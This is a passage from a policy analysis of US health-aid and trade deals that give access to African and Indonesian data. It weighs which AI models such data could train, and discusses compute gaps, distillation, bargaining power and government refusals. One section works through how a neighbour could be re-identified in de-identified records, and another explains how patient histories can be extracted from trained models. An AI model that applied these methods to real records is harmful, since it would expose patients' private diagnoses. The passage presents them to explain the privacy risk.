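Pfizer's gain is the best documented, and it came from the least detailed data. The data was valuable because Israel vaccinated quickly and could count the results nationwide, which Pfizer could not have reproduced by collecting records elsewhere.

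Huawei had the most opportunity to obtain detailed data because it worked directly on the networks and data centres. American contractors who help run health record systems in Kenya or Uganda would have a similar technical opportunity, although the confidentiality clauses in those countries' agreements at least limit what they may do with the data.

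## What models can be trained on these data

Monthly clinic totals are the data that American agencies and contractors are most likely to get, because the health agreements with Kenya and Uganda make aggregated data the rule. As an illustration of how much that is, suppose that 8,000 clinics, the number Kenya wants on its hospital software, each report 300 indicators a month for the seven years of access:

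8,000 clinics × 300 indicators × 84 months = 201.6 million numbers

These data are enough to train a model to predict how malaria follows the rains in each district, how measles spreads from one district to the next, or how many test kits a clinic will need. But a model can learn less from them than the total number of entries suggests, because neighbouring clinics' figures rise and fall together, many entries are zero, and the data cover only seven annual cycles. An epidemic that occurs once a decade may not appear in them.

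Developers pretrain frontier models on billions or trillions of examples, so 200 million numbers is very small by comparison. A spreadsheet of clinic totals also contains almost no language or reasoning.

The form of the data matters more than the quantity. *TWICE* (2026), a study of intensive care patients in Boston, describes a simulator trained on just over 200 million records from one Japanese hospital. The simulator generates possible futures for individual patients, which closely matched their real futures in event rates, laboratory values and timing. One hospital's records can therefore support predictions about a person, but a similar number of clinic totals from a whole country cannot.

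### Models that predict the next illness

Most recent models trained on patient records borrow the design of chatbots, but they learn to predict the next entry in a medical history, such as a diagnosis, prescription or test result, instead of the next piece of text. To estimate a patient's risk, the developer can use the model to simulate many possible futures from the patient's history. If 15 of 60 simulated futures contain a heart attack within two years, the estimated risk is 25 percent.

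Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind, Delphi-2M, on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British research study (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). It predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases a person will get next, and when. It has only 2.2 million weights, which the researchers found to be about the best size for that much data.

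The usual score for these models is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later developed a disease than to one who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 on volunteers whose records the researchers had held back from training, and 0.69 when they left a year's gap between the history and the diagnoses to predict.

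These scores are useful for planning health services but modest for predicting an individual's health. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's lives from the age of 60, about 17 percent of the predicted diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13 percent for a guess based on age and sex. A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the model did. They suggest health planners and insurers as possible users and note that such uses need less regulation than treatment decisions. A ministry that shares data to track HIV programmes probably doesn't have insurers in mind as users.

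In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained the same design on routine records from 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Its median AUC for the next diagnosis was 0.871. This is less impressive than it looks, because the next diagnosis typically came 42 days later, and doctors were probably already investigating many of those illnesses. The median fell to 0.713 when the model used records up to the end of 2022 to predict new diagnoses in 2024. Adding repeat diagnoses to the histories didn't help.

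The largest models come from Epic, an American company whose patient-record software many hospitals use. Its Cosmos database pools de-identified records of more than 300 million patients, and only health systems that contribute records may use it. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on the records of 118 million of these patients, a total of 151 billion tokens (the units in which a model reads its data). Across 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though it did worse at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol. Accuracy rose steadily with model and dataset size.

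Epic has since renamed the series Curiosity. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which has 4.3 billion weights, four times as many as its predecessor. The training data now also include records from 49 million children and new kinds of entry, such as blood pressure, drug doses and deaths. The model's errors in predicting laboratory results were 18 to 46 percent smaller than the previous version's, but its predictions of new disease in adults barely changed. The developers had also started recording laboratory values in finer steps, so better records may explain more of the improvement than the larger model does.

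Detailed measurements can make up for a small number of people. HealthFormer, the model in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), was trained on data from just over 15,000 people, with 667 measurements including blood, sleep and gut bacteria. In four other groups of people, it improved predictions for 27 of 30 outcomes, all of them new diseases or deaths. Its predictions also matched the direction of the effect in all 41 results its developers checked from published randomised trials.

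A national health system in Africa falls between these cases. A ministry with ten visits recorded for each of fifty million people would have about nine times as many entries as the Boston model was trained on, so it could clearly train a model like Delphi-2M. However, each patient's history would be thin. Epic's training data average nearly 1,000 events per patient, and a Kenyan patient would have far fewer even if each visit produced several entries. The records would also contain few of the detailed measurements used to train HealthFormer.

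### England's Foresight model

Foresight is the nearest parallel to a model of a whole country. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, according to the *Foresight AI case study* from NHS England, which runs the health service. The records contain more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, a shorter period than the seven years of access in Kenya and Uganda. NHS England calls the dataset "broad but shallow", and the researchers hope to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. The data and the model stay in a secure environment that NHS England controls. Amazon and the software company Databricks supply the computing power but have no access to the data or the model.

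NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after family doctors' representatives discovered that the training data included records from their practices that the health service had collected for Covid-19 research. The representatives asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. NHS England replied that an advisory group of family doctors had reviewed the data-sharing agreement, but agreed to stop while its data protection officer investigated, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

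The project was still on hold more than a year later, according to *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a patient privacy group. The group is a fierce critic of Foresight, but its account quotes the researchers' August 2026 paper. The researchers had trained the model on the full dataset and run initial tests, but had not asked to export any results before the pause, so outsiders still can't tell how accurate Foresight is. medConfidential also reports that a new legal direction in 2026 allowed wider reuse of the family doctors' records.

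The doctors objected to the purpose for which the records were used, and nobody alleged a leak. Uganda's MOU raises a similar issue because its confidentiality clause ties the data to tracking the agreement's results and accounting to Congress. NHS England could halt the work because it controlled the environment that held both the records and the model. A ministry that had already sent out copies would lack that control and could only complain.

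### Face images

Training a face recognition model requires several photographs of each of many people. The model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for the same person closer together and the lists for different people further apart. An identity register with one photograph per person is therefore less useful than its size suggests, unless someone links it to other images of the same people, such as photographs from a voter roll or camera footage.

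Face recognition systems make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. A false negative at a border usually just means the traveller has to see an officer, while a false positive in a police search can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

Both error rates vary between groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that the accuracy of most of the algorithms it tested depended on a person's sex, age or racial background. NIST still tracks these differences in *FRTE Demographics*, which includes a table of both rates by group, last updated in March 2025.

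Face recognition has become much more accurate overall. Grother, of NIST, charts the results of one American developer, Rank One Computing, from 2017 to 2026 and describes "broad durable gains". He also warns about the risk of using outdated algorithms. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in NIST's latest test of searching for one face among many. This is the company's own account, and an algorithm can rank well overall and still be much less accurate for some groups than for others.

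Face recognition errors still do harm. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, though video showed the suspect was not pregnant. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

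Training on more African faces would probably reduce some of these errors, which is the advantage CloudWalk reportedly wanted from Zimbabwe. That training would not have helped Woodruff much if officers treated a match as proof and ignored the video.

### Platform logs

The logs that Indonesia's trade agreement would let American companies send abroad could be much larger than any of the health datasets. Suppose a video platform has 100 million Indonesian users and records 50 actions per user per day, such as searches and skipped videos. In 30 days it would log 150 billion actions, about the number of tokens in the patient histories used to train Epic's first models.

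The same next-event design works here, predicting the next video instead of the next diagnosis. The most obvious use is a model that recommends videos or chooses advertisements, which the platform probably has already. The logs would improve a general-purpose model little, but users' comments and videos could improve its handling of Indonesian and the country's regional languages, which are much rarer online than English.

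### Pathogen sequences

Viral genetic sequences are long strings of letters, so developers can also train language models on them. The developer hides some letters, and the model learns to fill them in by comparing many related sequences. It can then score a mutation by how likely the altered sequence is. A very unlikely change probably damages the virus, while a more likely one may survive and spread.

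The review *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (2025) reports mixed results so far. It found very few recent studies of mutations in pathogens, including only two on the virus that causes Covid-19. Modelling of pathogens is less developed than modelling of human genes and proteins, so new pathogen data could matter more.

An outbreak adds little sequence data. Ebola's genome is about 19,000 letters long, so a thousand samples would yield about 19 million letters, nearly all of them identical from patient to patient. The few that differ are valuable because they show how the virus is changing and whether existing tests or vaccines might stop working.

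The physical samples are probably worth more to a vaccine developer than the sequences, which scientists often publish anyway. A laboratory that receives live virus under the specimen agreements can measure how well an antibody or drug blocks each variant. A developer can then fine-tune a model on those measurements, which nobody can get from the sequence alone.

Developers could also use blood samples to train models of human genetics, because the samples contain patients' DNA. Large genetic datasets, including UK Biobank's, come mostly from people of white European descent, and models trained on them can work poorly for people of other ancestries. African genomes would therefore be valuable to developers. But the model specimen agreement covers infectious diseases, so using the samples to study human genetics would stretch its purpose.

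### Performance on African patients

None of the tests of health-event models described above reports results for patients in Africa. The best-documented test in another country is of Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues ran, without retraining, on the records of 1.93 million Danes. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in Britain. Part of this small drop may be because the Danish registers lack information on smoking, drinking and weight. But Denmark and Britain have similar diseases and health systems, so the model would probably not do much better than this in Uganda.

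The drop would probably be larger in Uganda. UK Biobank's volunteers joined in middle age or later, while most Ugandans are under 20. The volunteers are also whiter, richer and better educated than the British population as a whole. Malaria is one of the most common reasons for Ugandans to visit a clinic, but it is rare in Britain.

Delphi-2M also learned record-keeping practices along with patterns of disease. Hospitals diagnose 93 percent of the sepsis cases in its data, so it predicts a sepsis rate eight times higher for people who have any other hospital record than for people without one. In a district where the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, a very ill person may have no hospital record, and the model would treat the missing record as a sign of good health.

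The choice of what to predict can cause the same problem. A widely used American algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were, according to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026). Spending would be an even worse guide to medical need where many people can't afford treatment.

The evidence that local data closes such gaps is indirect. The Boston model shows that a design from one country can work well after training on another country's records. But Zhu and colleagues didn't report how the British weights performed on Boston patients, so the gain from retraining is unknown.

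Epic's addition of children's data is a clearer example of filling a coverage gap, though the gap is in age, not geography. The Curiosity model's scores for new asthma cases and asthma attacks were comparable in children and adults. For sickle cell crisis, a painful complication of an inherited blood disorder, its AUC was between 0.820 and 0.847 for children, compared with 0.915 for adults. Adding children's data made the predictions usable, but not always as good as those for adults. Sickle cell disease is far more common in Africa than in the United States, so a children's hospital in Kampala would have good reason to check the model's sickle cell score on its own patients.

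Testing a foreign model would take much less data than training one. Nagarathnam and colleagues sampled 5,000 patients for many of their tasks and, where possible, included at least 500 who had experienced the event being predicted. A few thousand local patient histories with known outcomes would therefore show whether a foreign model works in Uganda.

### Tracing a person in de-identified records

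A few facts can be enough to find a neighbour's row in a de-identified file. Suppose she lives in a district of 300,000 people, about 150,000 of them women. If one in 60 of the women is her age, 2,500 remain. If one in 60 of those gave birth in a given month, knowing the month her first child was born leaves about 42. Knowing the month of her second child's birth cuts the expected number of chance matches to about 0.7, and knowing which of the district's 30 clinics she used for that birth cuts it to about 0.02. A row that fits is almost certainly hers, and it also contains every other diagnosis in her file.

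These numbers are rounded and illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the facts are independent, but it uses only facts a neighbour would know. *Medical world models in healthcare* also says that linked histories can identify people more easily than isolated records can. Each extra year of data or linked system makes a match easier, and the new health agreements encourage countries to link their systems.

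Totals are much safer but not completely safe. With 8,000 clinics and 300 indicators, many monthly figures will be one or two. If a village clinic reports one new HIV case in March, people who noticed which patients visited that month may be able to guess whose it is. Statistical offices often hide small counts for this reason.

### When a trained model reveals a record

A model's weights are not a copy of its training data, but a model can memorize a very unusual patient history. Someone who knows the early part of that history could enter it and have the model produce the rest, perhaps including a diagnosis the patient had kept secret. Someone can also find out whether a person's record was in the training data, because a model may give a history it was trained on a noticeably higher probability than similar ones. If all the data came from HIV clinics, this would reveal that the person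 had attended one.

The risk that a model memorises patient records grows with its capacity and with the number of times it trains on each record. Delphi-2M has between five and six weights per person in its training data, so it can't have stored everyone's history, though it could have stored a few unusual ones. Epic trained its newest model on roughly two and a half passes through its data. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes another patient simulator, which was pretrained for 82 passes. Its training used early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-back records stops improving and so limits memorisation.

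Shmatko and colleagues compared the histories Delphi-2M generated with real ones, and found them no more similar to the training data than to records held back from training. This is good evidence that the model doesn't leak records at random, but weaker evidence that it would protect someone from an attacker who already knows a good deal about them and enters those details. The researchers also trained a second model only on histories the first had generated. It scored 0.74 on real people, only slightly below the original, so a ministry might be able to give developers synthetic records in place of real ones.

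Developers who release such models have been cautious. Stanford researchers trained one only on de-identified records from about 2.5 million patients, but acknowledged in *EHRSHOT* (2023) that they had no solid theoretical guarantee that it wouldn't reveal medical data. They also checked every piece of text in its dictionary by hand and required researchers to register and sign an agreement before using it.

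Staff in a secure research environment inspect results before releasing them. They can spot a table with suspiciously small numbers, but they can't see whether a file of model weights contains someone's history, as *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out. medConfidential therefore argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers should take out only what they have learned and leave the model inside. A ministry faces the same problem when a supplier exports weights from the ministry's own servers.

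### Data, access and plausible models

The table compares each type of data with the access that governments have agreed to or reportedly given, and with the most plausible model.

| Data | Access under the deals | Plausible model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly clinic totals | the general rule in Kenya and Uganda, for seven years | forecasts of outbreaks and medical supplies |
| Patient histories | Uganda: logins to medical records, with unpublished permissions; Kenya: withheld "to the maximum extent practical" | a health-event model like Delphi-2M, if the logins allow bulk export; tests of foreign models on local patients |
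| Pathogen samples and sequences | on request, from at least eleven countries | models that score mutations; design of vaccines and tests |
| Travellers' biometric matches | capped searches, one traveller at a time, under the EU's April draft | scoring of travellers; little gain for face recognition |
| Zimbabwe's face images | accounts of a transfer to CloudWalk conflict | face recognition with fewer errors on black faces |
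| Indonesian platform logs | companies could send them to the United States more easily once the trade agreement is in force | recommendations and advertising |

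## Whether access changes who can train capable models

A government can hand over data that would train a useful model without changing who is able to build one. The receiver may already hold similar data, may have no right to train on it, or may lack the machines and engineers. Access shifts capability only if the data meet three conditions:

- they are scarce, so the developer could not get an equivalent elsewhere;
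- the developer may lawfully train on them, and they are detailed and reliable enough for the purpose;
- they reach a developer that has compute and skilled staff that others lack.

A company could ignore the legal restrictions on data access, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Those restrictions still bind firms that need a regulator's approval for a medical product, because they usually have to account for the data behind it.

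The more compute a country has, the more it can do with its data. Singh and Sengupta (2025), two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, express this as a formula in *Sovereign AI*. They score a country's data and compute each from 0 to 1, and part of its control over its own AI models depends on the product of the two scores. If a deal raises a country's data score from 0.5 to 0.7, the product rises by 0.18 when its compute score is 0.9, but by 0.02 when its compute score is 0.1. The formula is an assumption, not an estimate from evidence, and it suits large models better than small ones, which need hardly any compute.

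### Four kinds of data

Clinic totals are scarce because only ministries compile them, and American agencies may lawfully use them to track epidemics. But a district malaria forecast needs so little computing that a ministry statistician could train the model on a laptop. With the totals, the United States can make forecasts it otherwise couldn't, which matters more now that it has left the WHO, but it gains no ability that Uganda lacks.

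Patient records come closer to meeting all three conditions. Ugandan and Kenyan patient histories are scarce, because developers have trained the best-known health-event models on British, American and Japanese patients. The records would suit a specialised model, and American health-data firms have far more machine-learning staff than an African ministry. The obstacles are the agreements' limits on how the records can be used and the unpublished login permissions. If a contractor could export the records and had the right to train on them, access would change who could build a model of African patients.

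Biometric matches from visa-free travel do not give the US scarce data, because the Department of Homeland Security already holds hundreds of millions of identities. In 2018, Zimbabwe's face images were more likely to change who could train capable models, because African faces were scarce in training data and CloudWalk had engineers that Zimbabwe lacked. But nobody has shown that the images reached the company.

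An American platform's logs in Indonesia are a scarce kind of data, but the company already holds them in large volume and has a lot of compute. The trade agreement therefore gives it no new data and only makes the data it has easier to move. Indonesian developers get nothing from the clause, which protects an advantage that American companies already have.

### Frontier models and the compute gap

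A ministry's records would add very little to a frontier model's training data. If a country has 500 million recorded clinic visits of 20 tokens each, they total 10 billion tokens. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the pretraining data of today's large models at hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even with a total of 100 trillion, the clinic records would add only 0.01 percent, and most of that data would be repetitive codes and measurements. A year of logs from an Indonesian video platform with 100 million users might come to 1.8 trillion actions, or 1.8 percent if each action is one token, but a list of skipped videos teaches a model little about language or reasoning.

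China is a good test of whether plentiful data can make up for scarce compute. It has more than a billion internet users, but American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips would fill them.

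Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, chips made by the American company Nvidia, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent as much computing power, or 13 percent at the top of its range.

Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much capital and power as Colossus 2 for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capital cost at $6.4 billion and its power use at 170 megawatts, or roughly $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figures for Colossus 2 are $32,000 and 0.85 kilowatts.

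Horinger is only one site, and Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. But the supply of chips also suggests a large gap in compute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. China's huge domestic datasets haven't closed that gap, and African health records wouldn't either.

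### Research speed

The leading laboratories' own models also speed up their research, an advantage that no ministry could provide. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining this at the American developer Anthropic, with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

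*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of it to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. If it is even roughly right, a developer with a strong model gets further ahead each month, whatever data its rivals acquire.

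OpenAI's figures show a similar acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. By its measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The figures alone don't establish the cause, but better data may be part of it.

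There is good evidence that data matter a great deal to pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. To measure the contribution of better data, Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the published model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

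The gains came from public web pages, so they are weaker evidence for the importance of access deals than they appear. In 2019 the dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Later datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and developers trained filters to pick the most useful pages. They achieved the gains with skilled staff and compute, without any state's private records. Patel and Han also think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor material.

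### Generated data and distillation

The internet is finite, so developers increasingly train on text written by other models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works. If it works badly, they say, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they see no particular reason to expect that. If progress did stall, governments' unpublished archives would become more valuable. Developers of general-purpose models would probably want court judgments, parliamentary debates and broadcasts more than clinic registers, because the registers contain far less language and argument.

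Distillation means training one model on a strong model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

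In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation goes far beyond academic projects. They accuse six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, saving time and money. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

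An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for compute. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

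A few thousand answers from a frontier model can improve a general-purpose model, but a few million malaria totals can't. Chinese developers trying to catch up have gone to great trouble to get the outputs of American models. A government that wants to control who can build a frontier model would do better to watch chips and model outputs than health databases.

### Who would gain from specialised models

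Data matter much more for specialised models, because compute is rarely the obstacle. Delphi-2M, which predicts disease, has 2.2 million weights, so a university department could train a model like it. A developer with the health records and staff who know how to use them can build one.

Drug companies have the most to gain from the pathogen samples. Samples of a new virus are scarce, the specimen-sharing agreements exist to develop products, and the United States is allowed to pass samples to organisations with laboratories that few African countries can match. These agreements meet all three conditions more clearly than any of the health data agreements. African countries have reason to worry about what they will get back, since ProPublica notes that countries that hosted Covid-19 vaccine trials later struggled to obtain the shots they had helped to develop. Drug companies would also like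 patient histories, which can show how a medicine performs outside a trial, but the purposes in Uganda's agreement do not include following up on drugs for their makers.

Health-data firms are less certain to benefit. They can be worth a lot, as when CareBridge, a home care company founded by the lead US negotiator, Brad Smith, sold for a reported $2.7 billion in 2024. But a company that sells predictions to American insurers would learn little from Ugandan clinic records, for the same reasons that a model trained on Britons would do badly in Uganda. The records are worth most to companies that want to sell software to African health systems, and the contractors who help run those systems are best placed to build it.

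Government agencies could use the data for noncommercial purposes. American health officials would get earlier warning of outbreaks and a way to check results. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan digital rights lawyer, raised a more worrying use when he asked ProPublica whether the United States could deny him a visa because of his health. No published clause provides for this, but the memorandum makes an exception for uses required by law, which leaves some doubt.

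There is no documented case of a developer training a product on data supplied under the deals described above. Israel's figures gave Pfizer evidence about an existing vaccine, nobody has traced a CloudWalk product to data from Zimbabwe, and ProPublica's investigation of nine health agreements found no such product. This is only weak evidence that none exists or will exist, because the oldest of the health agreements is one year old, medical products take years to reach the market, and developers rarely disclose all their training data.

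### What a copy does to bargaining power

A country that shares its health records can still use them to treat patients and train its own models. But it loses exclusive access to them, and buyers pay less for data that a competitor already has.

Suppose two companies, A and B, want to train a diagnostic tool on a ministry's records. With sole access to the records, A expects to earn $10 million and B expects to earn $8 million. If both have access, competition cuts earnings to $3 million each. The ministry auctions exclusive access. B stops bidding at $8 million, so A wins for slightly more than that.

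If B already has a copy from working as a contractor under an aid agreement, and is free to use it, A can no longer buy exclusivity and will offer at most $3 million. B might pay the ministry to keep A out, but it only has to beat A's offer. The ministry gets about $3 million instead of $8 million, even though it still has all its records.

A legal ban on B's use of the copy would protect part of the price. How much depends on whether A believes anyone would enforce it. A leak has the same effect as a sale but brings in no money. According to ProPublica, someone recently listed the health data of about 500,000 UK Biobank participants for sale on a website run by Alibaba.

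The example leaves out several things that favour the ministry. New patients arrive every day, so an old copy loses value and the ministry can charge for fresh records. The health agreements weaken this advantage because they give access to live systems for years. Exclusivity is also not always best for the public. If ten companies build competing diagnostic tools, the ministry earns less from each licence but may pay much less for the tools.

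A government's bargaining power also depends on what its neighbours do. If Uganda, Rwanda and Kenya all share similar HIV records, a developer who wants to study East African patients doesn't need a fourth country, so with each agreement the next government can ask for less. Outbreak data are different, because an epidemic map is much less useful when a country is missing. Stephanie Psaki, the former US health security coordinator, told ProPublica that responding to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo required data and samples from all nine of its neighbours, and five of them had no deal. A government therefore keeps more bargaining power by withholding outbreak data than by withholding patient records.

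Zambia may have gained by waiting. Its revised agreement leaves out the clauses on patient data and specimens (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*). The government can still offer the patient data to someone else or keep it for its own use.

### The data colonialism argument

Many critics of the health deals think prices are the wrong way to look at them. *Datakolonialisme* (Spillebeen, 2026) reports that Nelson Amenya, the Kenyan activist who publicised a draft of the terms, called the agreement data extraction disguised as aid. Ssekamwa told ProPublica that Uganda's choice between exploitation and death was "the essence of digital colonialism".

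The best-known version of this idea is in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), by the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. They describe historical colonialism as having four parts: colonial powers took land, minerals and labour; they imposed unequal relations that kept the supply coming; most of the wealth went to the colonisers; and an ideology of civilisation and progress justified this.

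Couldry and Mejias argue that data collection is literally a new stage of colonialism, and that people in rich countries are subject to it too. In their account, the features of earlier colonialism have modern counterparts. Companies treat records of people's lives as a free raw material, and platforms and their terms of service keep people producing it. The profits go to a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, and the language of connection makes the arrangement seem natural.

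A common objection is that the word trivialises conquest and slavery. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing how both systems take resources, not how violent they are. Another objection is that data, unlike gold, stay with the people they came from. This is true, but the auction shows that a country can keep all its records and still lose most of what it could have earned from them.

A more serious problem is the theory's breadth. In 2019, Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré warned against "data universalism", accounts that treat the effects of data as the same everywhere. A Londoner whose phone tracks her shopping and a Ugandan whose HIV clinic opens its records to a donor both give up data, but their risks and their ability to refuse are very different. A theory about foreign extraction can also draw attention away from governments that misuse their own citizens' data, as critics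 say Uganda's government does with cameras. And it can make African negotiators look more passive than they were. Uganda, for example, negotiated the data-sharing term down from 25 years to seven.

The deals support the argument most strongly on unequal power, because Uganda would have risked more than a billion dollars of health aid by refusing. They support it less strongly on profit, because nobody has yet shown that a company has made money from the health data. The theory fits Indonesia's trade agreement better, because the data there come from people's daily use of platforms and the companies already earn money from them.

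### Models built in recipient countries

The aid also pays for electronic records that recipients could use themselves. A health ministry could train a disease model on its own patients' records, or use them to test a foreign model before buying it.

African developers have already built useful models, mostly without such records. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, adapted Meta's open Llama model to Swahili for a text-message service that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Researchers at Makerere University in Uganda trained models to spot malaria parasites in microscope images taken with a phone. The South African company Lelapa AI built a small language model from scratch, InkubaLM, for five African languages. Nigeria's government worked with a local company, Awarri, on a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English.

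These projects used text, speech and images that their developers gathered or labelled for the purpose, and several started from a foreign model that anyone can download. They show that a country can build something its people will use without a frontier data centre. They also suggest that access to national patient records has not been the main obstacle so far. Trained staff and money for computing probably matter more, and the health agreements do much more to digitise clinics than to provide either.

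India has a much larger budget. Its government has committed about $1.14 billion to a national AI programme that covers computing and models in Indian languages, according to Singh and Sengupta. That is about 3 percent of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. Singh and Sengupta conclude that India is stronger in data and compute than in control over models, partly because it has no coordinated way to maintain and update them after release. A ministry that gets a finished model from a contractor would face the same difficulty, since each update could make the ministry more dependent on the contractor.

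The terms of the aid may also leave gaps in the records it pays for. Amenya told Spillebeen that when the plans became public, many Kenyans refused to give their details to the community health workers who collect health information from households. If that continues, the gaps will hurt Kenyan developers more than American ones, because the Kenyan developers have no other national dataset to train on.

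## How states refuse, renegotiate and litigate

Kenyans can keep their own details out of the national records by turning a community health worker away, but to keep a whole country's records out of a deal, a government has to decline to sign or a court has to strike the deal down. Both have happened in Africa since December 2025, with very different consequences. Zimbabwe refused to sign and lost its American health aid. Zambia held out for ten months, then signed a text that, according to its government, leaves out the clauses it objected to. Kenya signed at once, and a year later a High Court judge declared its agreements void.

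### What the aid pays for and how long a state can wait

The United States had already cut much of its health aid before it made its offers. ISS Africa's *Trump's African health strategy falters* (March 2026) puts the new sums at an average of 40 percent below what the same countries had received over the previous five years. Governments were therefore deciding whether to accept the data clauses in return for less money than before.

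The remaining money mattered most for HIV. The United States paid for 84 percent of Zambia's HIV programme in 2024, and 1.3 million Zambians take antiretroviral drugs, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*. In Zimbabwe, 1.2 million people were getting treatment through US-supported programmes, according to AFP's *Zimbabwe pulls out of US health aid talks*. These figures are a better guide to a government's position than aid's share of its whole health budget. A ministry can postpone a new hospital, but patients who stop taking antiretrovirals fall ill again and can pass on the virus, sometimes in drug-resistant form.

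Dividing each offer by five years and by the country's population gives a rough idea of what a refusal costs. Zambia's final offer of $1.52 billion comes to about $14 per resident per year, assuming 22 million people. Uganda's comes to $7.49 and Kenya's to about $6. Zimbabwe's $367 million comes to about $4.30, assuming 17 million people, and Ghana's $109 million to about 60 cents, assuming 35 million. Of these five governments, the two that refused, Zimbabwe and Ghana, had the least money per person at stake. The pattern is loose, since Liberia accepted about $4.50 on weaker terms than Uganda's or Kenya's.

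Other donors are unlikely to fill the gap. Germany's development minister, Reem Alabali Radovan, said in Nairobi in April that Germany could not make up for the American cuts alone, according to DW's *Why Ghana walked away from a US health deal* (2026). That leaves governments to rely on domestic taxes. Ghana's government found emergency money in its own budget after losing American support. Zimbabwe has long collected an AIDS levy on top of income tax, and it assured the United States that it could sustain its HIV work, ZimLive reported.

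How long a state can hold out depends on who pays for its services in the meantime. The United States announced in February that it would wind down its health aid to Zimbabwe and ended the programmes at the end of September, which gave Zimbabwe about seven months to prepare. Washington gave Ghana until 24 April to conclude its talks, and DW reported that Zambia had until May to sign or lose its funding. Both dates passed, and by October the United States had signed with Zambia and sent Ghana a new text. The deadlines were therefore flexible, at least for governments that stayed open to a deal. But a government can't know this in advance, and if it guesses wrong, it loses the money for drugs and salaries.

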